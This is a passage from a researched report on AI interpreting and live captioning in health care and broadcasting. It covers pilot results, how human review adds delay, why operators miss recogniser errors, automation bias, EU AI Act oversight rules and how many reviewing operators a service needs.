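| Children's Hospital Los Angeles | Drafts of discharge instructions, which interpreters correct | Not part of the pilot |
| Contra Costa Health | Draft translations for human review | People, with limited discretion for clinicians in emergencies |
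| Asian Health Services | Forms and outreach material, with staff review | People only |
| Aliados Health | Rules for choosing and using tools, before any AI translation | Not part of the project |
| Health Plan of San Joaquin | Machine drafts, with human review | People only |
| California Health and Human Services Agency | Web pages, benefit forms and presentations, with human review | Not part of the pilot |

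The children's hospital reported the largest gain. Interpreters had spent up to two hours translating the documents for each discharge, and the AI drafts cut this to between five and ten minutes. More than 99% of the Spanish summaries were "medically acceptable", although the vendor, Jaide Health, ran that evaluation with feedback from the hospital's interpreters.

Those results don't transfer to live conversation. An interpreter can spend ten minutes correcting a discharge summary before the family sees it, but a patient on the telephone hears each sentence within seconds. Officials at the state agency told Haynes that live interpreting leaves a person no time to check or fix the output.

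But commercial use has moved ahead of these pilots. Haynes reports that customers already use Opalite's software in clinical discussions. No Barrier had more than 150 sites in 12 states early in 2026, and by December Heldenberg reported more than 300 sites in 17 states. Live AI interpreting is therefore spreading through American health care with little published evidence on how well its handovers work.

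### When no interpreter is available

The best argument for AI interpreting is that patients often have to manage without a human interpreter. Contra Costa Health employs 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages, and coverage is thinnest at night, when the alternative to software may be a relative, a child or gestures. Staff told Haynes that emergency and maternity patients sometimes speak languages that neither the health system nor its outside interpreting service covers. They also reported dropped calls and outdated equipment.

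Telephone interpreting costs health organisations about $2 to $5 a minute, or $20 to $50 for a ten-minute call. AI vendors claim to cut that by 50% to 70%, which would save $10 to $35. A call that switches to a human interpreter saves less, because the clinic pays for both and the interpreter has to repeat part of the conversation.

AI tends to be weakest in the languages where interpreters are hardest to find, because there is less training data for those languages. LanguageLine's human interpreters cover more than 240 languages, but its AI covers ten. For a patient who speaks Khmu, one of the rare languages at Contra Costa, AI interpreting may be no easier to get than a human interpreter. AI can still give Spanish interpreters more time for medical conversations by handling routine calls, but those interpreters can't interpret for the Khmu speaker.

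Lopez Vera objects mainly to the routine use of AI interpreting. She argues that replacing interpreters with software would give people who do not speak English a lower standard of care and treat it as normal. She also worries about privacy, because many systems send what the patient says to outside servers. But she accepts that AI may help when no interpreter is available, and deliberately leaves aside whether AI is better than nothing.

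Many people in the industry doubt even that. Only 8% of respondents to the task force's survey agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none. But most of the reported answers came from people who provide or request interpreting, some of whom could lose work to AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what patients would choose in an emergency.

Supporters and critics therefore disagree more about what happens once a clinic has the software than about the patient who has nobody to interpret. A manager who sees that every call now has some form of interpreting may stop paying for human interpreters at night, which would worsen the shortage that justified the AI. Jeffrey Miller of the Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that quality would "not have enough of a voice" if cost and speed became the focus. A clinic could watch for this by recording how many high-risk conversations had a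 qualified interpreter before and after it introduced AI, with separate figures for nights and for each language.

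## How review adds delay, and when text or speech is released

An operator needs time to correct a word or take over a conversation, and the speaker usually keeps talking. In the meantime, the service can hold the machine's output until the operator has had time to check it, release everything immediately and correct it later, or hold only the parts that look doubtful.

### Where the seconds go

Suppose a lecturer says "take fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "take fifty milligrams". The service sends the number to an operator, who corrects it. The times below are invented and are measured from when the lecturer finishes saying "fifteen".

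| Stage | What happens | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The software writes "fifty" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for context | The software waits for the next words, then flags the number | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Queueing | The operator finishes an earlier flag | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Reaction | The operator replays the sound and notices the error | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Correction | The operator types "fifteen" | 2.5 | 7.5 |
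| Display | The new word reaches the screen | 0.2 | 7.7 |

At 150 words a minute, the lecturer says another 19 words during this delay. A faster recogniser would save half a second at most. There is no wait for an operator if one is free, but the wait can grow far beyond two seconds in a difficult passage.

The wait for context is hard to avoid because software often can't tell where a phrase ends until the speaker has said more. In an example from Paul and colleagues, whose translation technology was used by companies at Expo 2025 in Osaka, the program detects the end of a phrase two words late, a delay of 0.8 seconds at the lecturer's pace.

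On captioned calls, captions usually appear one to three seconds after the voice, but 10 to 15 seconds after it when a human assistant falls behind, according to Engelke, Colwell and Engelke (2022) in *Semiautomated relay method and apparatus*, an Ultratec patent. Thomson, Black and colleagues (2020) note in *Switching Between Speech Recognition Systems*, a Sorenson patent application, that respeaking also adds delay.

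### Holding text while an assistant can correct it

In Ultratec's early design, which Engelke, Colwell and colleagues patented in 2003, text waits in a buffer before it reaches the user. An assistant respeaks the caller's words into a recogniser, and the text appears on the assistant's screen. The software gives each word an ageing time, during which the assistant can touch the word and say or type a replacement. When the time runs out, the software sends the word to the user and changes its colour on the assistant's screen. Playback of the caller's voice pauses during a correction, and the software can cut silences from the recording afterwards to help the assistant catch up.

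The user reads the words in order and never sees a word change, but correct words are delayed as long as wrong ones. In the lecture example, the software would have to hold every word for seven seconds to catch the wrong dose. With a five-second hold, "fifty" would appear two seconds before the operator finished typing.

In the Ultratec design, the ageing time can rise when the assistant is inexperienced or makes many corrections, and the user can adjust it with a slider that runs from "faster transcription" to "fewer errors". The first words of a sentence can go out sooner, because the inventors found users most sensitive to delay there. They give no data for this, but it is plausible because an early "yes" or "well" tells the user that the other person has begun to answer. A longer hold does not guarantee better text, as Kuhn and colleagues found no significant gain when some editors worked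 from delayed audio.

The design also delays the caller's voice so it reaches the user at about the same time as the text. In another Ultratec patent document, Engelke also says that such a delay helps the user follow the call. But the delay slows the conversation, because the user can't answer a question before it arrives. With a five-second delay, the caller would wait at least five seconds for every reply and might start talking again.

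A held word leaves the queue when its time runs out, whether or not the assistant has looked at it. Held text looks finished, so a user may wrongly assume that somebody has approved every word.

### Showing a draft and correcting it

A later design for captioned calls sends the recogniser's draft to the user at once. If the assistant changes a word, the service sends a correction that replaces the text on the user's screen. In the lecture example, "fifty" would appear after 0.7 seconds and become "fifteen" seven seconds later. Readers could keep up with the lecturer, but anyone who wrote down the dose and missed the correction would have the wrong one.

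How a correction appears also affects reading. Romriell, Brooksby and colleagues (2016), in *Methods and Apparatuses Related to Text Caption Error Correction*, a CaptionCall patent, give the example of a caption that reads "going to top at the grocery door on my way home". Backspacing to the first error would delete nine words to fix two, "top" and "door", which they consider distracting. Adding the right words at the end would leave the user to work out where they belong. Their system replaces the block of text in place and marks the corrected words.

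In-place correction helps only while the text is still visible. If a two-line caption holds about 15 words, the dose the lecturer mentioned will have scrolled away before the correction arrives. The service would then have to add a line that makes sense by itself, such as "Correction: take fifteen milligrams".

Visible corrections remind readers that the text may still change. They may also lead readers to wait until each line stops changing before believing it, which would lose the time saved by showing a draft first.

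### Holding only the doubtful words

A service can hold only the flagged dose, leaving a gap, as in "take … milligrams", and fill it later. The other words then arrive on time, but the reader gets the dose out of order. The service can instead hold everything after the flag as well, which keeps the words in order but stops the caption. In the example, about 15 words would collect in the six seconds between the flag and the correction, then appear all at once.

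| Policy | Ordinary words appear after | "Fifteen" appears after | "Fifty" stays on screen for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything for seven seconds | 7.7 s | 7.7 s | 0 s |
| Show a draft, then correct it | 0.7 s | 7.7 s | 7.0 s |
| Hold the flagged word and leave a gap | 1.7 s | 7.7 s | 0 s |
| Hold the flagged word and all words behind it | 1.7 s, or up to 7.3 s behind a flag | 7.7 s | 0 s |

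Leaving a gap works best here, but only because the software flagged the number. Without a flag, "fifty" would stay on the screen uncorrected. Readers may also trust the words around a gap too much, assuming that an operator has checked them when the software just didn't flag them.

Frequent flags make this policy unworkable. At 21 flags a minute, the rate in the earlier lecture calculation, a new one arrives about every three seconds, so the caption would be full of gaps or would hardly move. Holding only a few high-risk words, such as doses, makes more sense, with a time limit after which the service shows the word and marks it as unchecked.

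### Counting changes on the screen

Captions can also change without an operator when the software revises its own guesses. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2019) measured these changes in a Google system that retranslates the current sentence whenever more words arrive. In one example, the system first translated a German sentence as "New Medicines may be ovarian cancer", then changed "be" to "slow" when the verb arrived.

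Their measure, erasure, counts every token from the first change to the end of the text, so this revision scores three. They add up the erasures and divide the total by the length of the final text. On English talks translated into German, they also measured the average delay until each word stopped changing.

| Method | Delay until final | Erased tokens per final token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
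| Show every new translation | 4.13 s | 2.11 | 20.40 |
| Favour the earlier wording | 3.00 s | 0.72 | 20.03 |
| Withhold the last ten tokens | 5.98 s | 0.53 | 20.40 |
| Favour the earlier wording and withhold the last five tokens | 4.11 s | 0.12 | 20.17 |

The combined method removed about 94% of the erasure with almost no change in delay or quality. A service that plans to show drafts should probably stabilize them this way first, so that viewers can more easily tell an operator's corrections from the software's revisions.

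However, erasure exaggerates the effect of in-place corrections. The repair to the grocery sentence would score nine, although the reader would see only two words change. Software can instead analyse the display frame by frame, as in a test of translated captions that DeepL (2026) commissioned from the research company Slator. DeepL reports that its captions were rewritten 37.6% less than those in Microsoft Teams and 54.7% less than those in Zoom. These figures don't measure how much more readers understood.

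### Repairing speech aloud

Spoken output can't be erased once a listener has heard it. If the voice wrongly says "fifty milligrams", the operator or the software has to say something like "Correction: fifteen milligrams, not fifty". The correction must name the error, because "fifteen milligrams" alone could sound like a second dose. Corrections also take time away from the translation. Five a minute at three seconds each would take up 15 seconds, so the voice would have to speed up or fall further behind.

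Holding doubtful output is therefore more valuable in speech than in text, but also more awkward. A gap in speech can't be filled later, so everything after a held phrase has to wait, and the listener hears silence. A few seconds of silence may be worth it to check a dose or a negation, but small errors of style are usually better left uncorrected.

The translation system shown at Expo 2025 replaces its quick chunk translations with a whole-sentence version, without any human review. In an example about a savings plan from its training material, the chunk version opens with "Same as the product I introduced the other day" and ends with the refund, while the sentence version opens with "If you cancel your plan" and puts the comparison last. Viewers reading on a screen would see the whole sentence reordered. A spoken service would have to keep the chunk version, which is clumsy but complete.

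The second translation starts from the same transcript, so it would probably repeat a wrong dose. A person or another recogniser would have to go back to the audio to correct it.

### How much delay and rewriting people tolerate

There is little evidence from telephone calls. Engelke, Colwell and Engelke write that text several seconds behind the voice can confuse users, and their 2022 patent covers an on-screen display of the delay in seconds. Their claim about confusion reflects a company's experience rather than a published experiment.

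People may accept long delays when the alternative is worse. In the Japanese meetings that Takagi and colleagues captioned, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants valued the full wording even though it arrived up to a minute late on average. Captions this late help someone follow a meeting but make it very hard to join the discussion.

Rewriting subtitles on screen, which makes them flicker, may harm understanding less than it appears to. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), people answered questions about speech they had followed through live translated subtitles. They scored 0.36 out of 1 without flicker and 0.33 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score in an offline condition was 0.59, so following the translation live seems to have reduced comprehension much more than flicker did. In this system, 90%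 of words reached their final form within three seconds of translation and 99% within seven.

People dislike changes to text already on screen. The single tester in *Presenting Simultaneous Translation in Limited Space* (2020) named unstable translations and display resets as the main problem, although small changes did not distract him from new text. Users of an experimental dictation tool in *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) called changes to an on-screen summary disruptive.

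In Britain, Ofcom recommends that live subtitles lag the speech by no more than 4.5 seconds on average across a broadcaster's live programmes. The limit used to be three seconds. According to Ofcom's *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024), the new figure matches the best delays that some broadcasters had achieved, so it is based on what is practical rather than on what viewers can comfortably follow.

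Broadcasters and viewers disagreed about the three-second figure. Sky considered 4.5 to 6.5 seconds more realistic, depending on the type of programme. The National Association of Deafened People wanted to keep three seconds, and cited research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing participants ranked delay as their highest priority in live subtitling. The Desk (2024) reported that Paramount told the regulator it aims for no more than four seconds but can't guarantee it.

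Ofcom's target for subtitle delay is an average, so a broadcaster could meet it with a delay of three seconds on news and six on an equal amount of sport. Ofcom also accepts longer delays for news and emergency announcements if the extra time makes the subtitles more accurate, which leaves some time for review where errors matter most. Broadcasters can also gain time by letting subtitles bypass some of the processing that delays the picture and sound.

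Viewers in Ofcom's research complained about delays, but on-air corrections also distracted them, and some had stopped watching live programmes because of problems with the subtitles. Neither holding text back nor correcting it on air will therefore satisfy everyone. The BBC added that subtitles sometimes speed up to clear a delay, which makes them hard to follow, and Ofcom's guidance asks for a smooth flow. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of AI writing tools, offers indirect support, since its participants found text uncomfortable when it appeared at a different pace from their reading. A service that holds captions should release the backlog gradually, even though this prolongs the delay.

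Similar expectations may soon apply to streaming. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) proposes an accessibility code under which the most-used services would report to Ofcom each year on the accuracy and timing of their subtitles.

### Timing the first version and the correction

Ofcom defines delay as the time between the speech and the live subtitles, and sets no separate target for corrections. In the lecture example, showing a draft does very well by this measure because words appear after 0.7 seconds, even though the correct dose takes 7.7 seconds to appear.

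Averaging the delays for corrected and uncorrected words hides how long readers wait for corrections. Suppose the service shows 150 words a minute after 0.7 seconds and corrects five of them after 7.7 seconds. The average delay to the final version is only 0.9 seconds, although readers waited nearly eight seconds for each corrected word. The service should therefore measure how long every word takes to first appear and, separately, how long each corrected word takes to appear in its correct form. It should report the slowest cases as well as the averages, since a call that is usually two seconds behind may sometimes be 15 seconds behind.

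Arivazhagan and colleagues count a word as final only when it and every word before it have stopped changing. When the operator replaces "fifty", all the words that followed it on the screen become final only at that moment, even if they were right from the start. One late correction would therefore increase the measured delay for the whole passage.

The average correction time leaves out errors that nobody corrects. An operator who fixed only the easy errors would lower the average while leaving more mistakes on the screen, so the average means little without the number of errors that remained.

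## What operators catch and what they miss

An error can stay on the screen because the operator ran out of time, or because the operator read it and did not notice. Researchers who study people looking for errors count two things. The hit rate is the share of wrong words the operator catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right words the operator changes. Signal detection theory combines them into sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a person tells wrong words from right ones, and criterion (c), which measures how much evidence they need before they act:

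d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.01) is −2.33. The figures below are invented.

| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Later, more cautious | 40% | 0.5% | 2.32 | 1.41 |
| Later, less able to tell | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |

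An operator's hit rate can fall by the same amount whether they have become more cautious or less able to tell right from wrong words. A more cautious operator leaves more doubtful words alone, which clearer instructions might change. One who has become less able to tell the difference probably needs a rest or better sound. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise attention research for relying on hit rates, which can't separate these cases.

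### What highlighting does

Many correction tools mark low-confidence words and leave the rest of the text visible. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2008) had 16 people dictate short news paragraphs and click on the recogniser's errors. In half of the trials, the software underlined doubtful words in red.

| Errors found | No underlining | Underlining |
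|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence errors, which the software could underline | 81% | 92% |
| High-confidence errors, which it left plain | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

Only the rise from 81% to 92% was statistically significant. The fall from 82% to 71% could be chance. If it was real, people may have checked the underlined words more carefully and the others less carefully, which would explain why the total barely changed. Underlining did not save time either.

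If both changes are real, underlining gains 11 points on flagged errors and loses 11 on unflagged ones, so it helps only when more than half of the errors are flagged. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine recognisers. Even with the best cut-offs, two flagged less than half of the errors and two flagged exactly half.

The people in the 2008 experiment had just read the paragraph aloud and could take their time. Kuhn and colleagues tested conditions closer to live captioning. They had 36 native German speakers correct Whisper transcripts of three-minute recordings as the audio played, without being able to replay it. Each person worked once with no words underlined, once with about 4% underlined, and once with 13% to 21% underlined. Word error rate fell by 47%, 48% and 45% in those conditions, and the differences were not significant.

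With the sparser marks, the odds that an editor changed an error were 2.64 times as high if the software had underlined it, but underlining made no significant difference with the denser marks. Of the sixteen people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore them.

The figure of 2.64 compares different errors, and low-confidence errors may be easier to spot even without underlining. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants found both kinds equally often when nothing was underlined, but they already knew what the text should say.

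Vertanen and Kristensson thought that highly accurate confidence scores would probably help people find more errors, but a study of written translation gives some reason to doubt this. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professionals edited machine translations with several kinds of error marks. Whether people or software made the marks changed their effect only modestly. The subject, the language and the editor's speed mattered more.

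Vertanen and Kristensson's software also underlined gaps where a word might be missing. Their recogniser produced a confusion network, which includes the probability that the speaker said nothing at a given point. A service whose recogniser provides such a network could therefore flag some missing words.

### Errors that look right

A speech recogniser's errors are real words, so an editor can't find them by looking for misspellings, as they often can with typing mistakes. An incorrect "fifty" in "Take fifty milligrams" may get a high confidence score because it fits the sound and the sentence, and it looks right to the editor for much the same reason. The software and the editor therefore tend to miss the same errors.

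Suppose the system fails to flag 30% of errors, and an editor who reads everything overlooks half of all errors. If the two failures were unrelated, 15% of errors would be neither flagged nor caught by the editor. If the editor overlooks 80% of the unflagged errors because they look plausible, that share rises to 24%.

Errors can be hard to notice by ear too, which matters for an interpreter who monitors a synthetic voice. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 people speak short sentences and then listen to a synthetic voice read out the recogniser's text. Participants located 62% of the missing words, 49% of the wrong words and only 2% of the added words. Yet at least 86% of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify, so an operator's own impression is a poor guide to how much they miss.

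Knowing what the speaker has already said helps people catch plausible errors. If a lecturer mentions a trial with sixty patients and a later caption says "sixteen patients", an editor who heard the first mention may notice the conflict. An editor who joined between the two mentions can judge only by the sound, and the two numbers sound alike on a bad line. No published experiment appears to measure how many more errors late arrivals miss. The nearest evidence is from *Scribe*, whose typists responded slowly when they heard disconnected pieces of audio.

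### Accepting the machine's version

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and disregard evidence against it. Caption editors are constantly exposed to it because the machine's wording often appears on screen before they have decided what the speaker said. No experiment seems to have measured the bias in live captioning or interpreting, so the figures here come from medical imaging.

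*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

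Caption editors may be less easily misled because they can compare the text with the speaker's voice. The effect of AI errors on reviewers also varies between tasks. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

Wrong flags can also make people see problems that are not there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of a set of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. A new caption editor might similarly change a correct word because the software flagged it. Vertanen and Kristensson found no such effect, but their participants knew the right words.

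Experience reduced the bias in all three medical studies. Professional captioners may therefore resist it better than the students and volunteers who take part in most captioning experiments.

### Attention over a long session

People who watch for brief signals detect fewer of them as time passes. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Mackworth's experiments in 1948. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The decline comes earlier in harder tasks and is larger when signals are short or events follow one another quickly. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.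 Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed.

Caption editors might be especially prone to this decline because captions move quickly and errors soon scroll away. But an editor with nine errors a minute to fix is busy, unlike a radar operator waiting for a rare signal, so the research probably applies better to a standby interpreter who listens to a mostly accurate AI system. Kuhn and colleagues' editing sessions lasted three or ten minutes, too short to show much of a decline, although editors already found the ten-minute sessions demanding.

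People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

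A better recogniser may therefore make its operator worse at catching the remaining errors, but it is still worth having. If the same rates applied to captions, a recogniser that makes ten errors per 100 words would leave 1.6 after review, and one that makes a single error would leave 0.3.

### What might help

A service that shows operators only flagged words could also show them a few unflagged words chosen at random. I found no test of this in live captioning or interpreting. In the earlier lecture calculation, each minute had 129 unflagged words, 2.7 of them errors, so a sample of five a minute would include an error about once every ten minutes. Sampling can show how many errors go unflagged, but it would let operators fix very few of them.

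The figures on rare targets suggest that planting errors might keep operators alert when real ones are scarce. I found no captioning study that tested this. The service would have to plant the errors in text that the audience can't yet see, and restore the right word if the operator missed one. Planted errors would also leave operators less time to correct real ones, so the method makes little sense when the recogniser already makes nine errors a minute.

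Audio replay lets an operator check a plausible word against what the speaker said, but new speech arrives in the meantime. Kuhn and colleagues deliberately left replay out, and no live experiment comparing editors with and without it was found. Nowrin and Vertanen tested a related idea by slowing a synthetic voice only when the recogniser was unsure. Listeners correctly judged whether a sentence contained an error 85% of the time, compared with 76% when the voice was always slow and 80% at normal speed. The difference between 85% and 80% was not significant. Selective slowing took only 7% longer than normal speed, which suggests that replay should focus on doubtful passages.

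The timing of the decline in attention suggests shorter shifts, of perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, but no study turned up that compares shift lengths in caption review or AI interpreting. At each change, the new operator also lacks context unless they start listening before taking over.

Adding a second checker has better support, though the evidence comes from mammograms. Kunar cites experiments in which two people who searched the same image missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs who worked together became better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while people who worked separately became more willing to report one. The evidence from captioning is less encouraging. Single editors in Kuhn and colleagues' highlighting study removed nearly half of the errors, while groups of three in their other experiment removed only a third. The recordings and tools differed, so this doesn't show that extra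 editors do harm, but it gives no sign that errors fall in proportion to the number of editors.

Kunar had 20 untrained people judge each mammogram before showing them the software's marks, then let them change their answers. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, people who could choose whether to see the marks asked for them on only 34% of images and missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically. A caption tool could show each line plain for a second or two and then underline the doubtful words, but the editor would have to look at moving text twice.

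Warning people that the software makes mistakes may also help, as *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found with mammograms. Kuhn and colleagues gave their editors such a warning, but highlighting still brought no overall gain.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers miss, and Kuhn and colleagues' warning suggests that awareness alone may do little.

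Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so most captioning and interpreting services appear to fall outside it. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III, in areas that include education, employment, migration and justice.

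Software is not automatically high-risk because it is used in an area such as the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, part of its draft guidance, puts software that transcribes court hearings outside the high-risk class, even when it works from live audio and its errors could affect people's rights. The classification could change if the software also selected the key arguments for a judge.

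Asylum interviews are a closer case. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* exempts software that transcribes interviews or translates the transcripts, on the grounds that this is preparation for a decision. A system loses the exemption if it introduces elements that were not in the applicant's statements. This condition seems to be meant for systems designed to add content, and the draft guidance does not address a speech recogniser that invents a sentence by mistake. Its examples concern records for the case file, not live interpreting between an officer and an applicant.

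Interprefy's *The EU AI Act and AI Speech Translation* concludes that live translation at ordinary conferences and webinars is not high-risk, and that the more relevant duty is to tell people when AI is in use. Interprefy sells AI speech translation, but the Commission's draft also suggests this. An interpreting system for clinics could still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device, though software that only translates probably would not. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and August 2028 for regulated products.

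## How many operators a live service needs

A live service needs enough operators to do all the checking, plus some spare capacity so that flags don't wait too long. In the lecture used earlier, the software flags 21 words a minute, of which 6.3 are real errors and 14.7 are false alarms. If an operator takes six seconds to fix an error and two to dismiss a false alarm, the work comes to:

6.3 × 6 + 14.7 × 2 = 67 seconds a minute

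This is a load of 1.12 operators. A single operator would fall seven seconds further behind every minute, and a word flagged at the end of a 50-minute lecture would wait six minutes for review.

### From load to waiting time

Two operators have enough time in total to review the flags, but flags arrive irregularly, so both operators will sometimes be busy when another flag comes in. Telephone engineers use the Erlang C formula to estimate how often this happens. In the formula, a is the load, n is the number of operators, s is the average time per flag, here 3.2 seconds, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

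w = (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)

Chance of waiting = w ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (n − 1)! + w)

Mean wait = chance of waiting × s ÷ (n − a)

With two operators, w is 1.43 and the chance of waiting is 1.43 ÷ (1 + 1.12 + 1.43), or 40%. The mean wait is 0.40 × 3.2 ÷ 0.88, or 1.5 seconds. The last row of the table shows ten such lectures sharing 13 operators.

| Operators | Flags that wait | Mean wait | Flags that wait over 5 s | Share of time busy |
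|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.5 s | 10% | 56% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.2 s | 0.6% | 37% |
| 13, shared by ten lectures | 51% | 0.9 s | 3% | 86% |

With two operators, the mean wait is 1.5 seconds, but one flag in ten waits more than five seconds for review. A third operator nearly eliminates these long waits but has little to do.

The formula is sensitive to slow checks. If one flag in 20 were a garbled clause that took 15 seconds to check, the load would rise from 1.12 to 1.33, and the mean wait with two operators would double to 3.0 seconds.

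### Sharing operators between events

Ten lectures with two operators each would need 20 people, but a shared pool of 13 gives a shorter mean wait because the lectures rarely all get busy at once. Planners often use a square-root rule, which sets spare capacity in proportion to the square root of the load, so ten times the load needs only about three times the spare capacity.

Large call centres benefit in the same way. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum's 2003 paper *Telephone Call Centers* reported that the best ones kept hundreds of agents busy 90% to 95% of the time and still answered about half of callers immediately.

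But a caption operator who moves between lectures has to work out what each speaker is talking about. If that adds one second to every flag, the load rises from 11.2 to 14.7, which is more than 13 operators can handle. The pool would need 17 operators to bring the mean wait back below a second. With two extra seconds per flag, it would need about 20, and sharing operators would save nothing. Operators should therefore stay with the same few lectures where possible and move only when another queue grows long.

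Languages also divide the pool of operators. Suppose five of the lectures are in English and five in Spanish, and no operator knows both languages. If seven operators cover English and six cover Spanish, the mean wait is 1.1 seconds in English but 6.6 in Spanish. A seventh Spanish operator would cut the Spanish wait to 1.1 seconds too. Subjects such as medicine and law split the pool further.

Call centres use skills-based routing, which sends each caller to the most suitable free agent. The routing rules can become very complex, according to Gans and colleagues. A captioning service could also adjust how much it flags. If it were short of Spanish speakers, for example, it could flag only the most doubtful Spanish words. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats how much work to leave to software and how to divide staff between queues as a single decision.

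### Bursts of flags

Erlang C assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate. Bad sound breaks that assumption, because a speaker who turns away from the microphone can produce dozens of flags in a minute.

Suppose the lecture still averages 21 flags a minute, but nine of every ten minutes have 14 flags and the tenth has 84. Checking those 84 takes 269 seconds of work, and two operators can do only 120 seconds of work in a minute. A flag raised at the end of that minute would wait 74 seconds, and the queue would take two minutes to clear. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary doubtful word is not worth checking after about ten seconds, so the service should drop most of these flags.

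A pool handles bursts better. If only one of the ten lectures has a bad minute at a time, the total load stays at 11.2, which 13 operators can cover. But if bad minutes fell at random, they would overlap in two or more lectures about a quarter of the time, raising the load to at least 14.9. A fault in a recogniser shared by all ten lectures would overwhelm the pool.

In many services, demand varies significantly more than the standard assumption allows. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) cites a long list of studies that found this, and concludes that the square-root rule needs a larger margin. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies a more extreme case, in which a driverless car that asks for help may need several remote operators at once. Similarly, if one garbled clause in a caption produces six separate flags, two free operators will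 not reach the last pair for about six seconds. The software could instead send the whole clause to one operator, who would need to listen to it only once.

A burst also makes the confidence threshold harder to set. As explained earlier, a service should send fewer items to people as the queue grows. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that it should send more when the software becomes less reliable, provided that the added harm from errors outweighs the added congestion. Bad sound both lengthens the queue and makes the recogniser less reliable, so these two rules conflict. A captioning service could stop flagging ordinary words but keep checking doses and negations.

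Wang and Rachev also show when adjusting the threshold stops working. If output that is too risky to release unchecked arrives faster than people can check it, either the queue grows without limit or the service releases some of it unchecked. Only more staff or less work can fix this. Their model assumes that people never tire or make mistakes, so a real service would reach the limit sooner.

### When to hand over the whole session

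A person should take over when correcting the software's captions takes more effort than captioning the speech by hand. *Queue & AI* (2026) states more generally that AI reduces the workload only if reviewing its output and dealing with missed errors together take less human attention than doing the task without AI.

Even for the lecture, checking the flags takes more labour than stenography. It takes 67 seconds of editors' time per minute of speech and still leaves four errors a minute, while a stenographer spends 60 seconds. Review might still make sense if editors are cheaper or easier to find than stenographers.

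During an event, the service could use the share of flags that expire unchecked to decide when to call a captioner. In the bad minute above, two operators could handle about 38 of the 84 flags, so more than half would expire. If that happened two minutes in a row, the service could call a captioner, then wait for several good minutes before returning to software.

The kind of error matters too. Mansoor and colleagues distinguish between recognition errors, formatting errors such as a number written in words instead of digits, and audio that the app never sent to the recogniser. Editors can tolerate odd formatting, but they have no text to correct when the audio never reached the recogniser, so that failure justifies a handover even if the software has flagged nothing.

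The person who takes over has to be a trained captioner or respeaker, because ordinary transcription is too slow for live use. Gaur and colleagues note that it can take more than five times as long as the recording.

### When nobody is free

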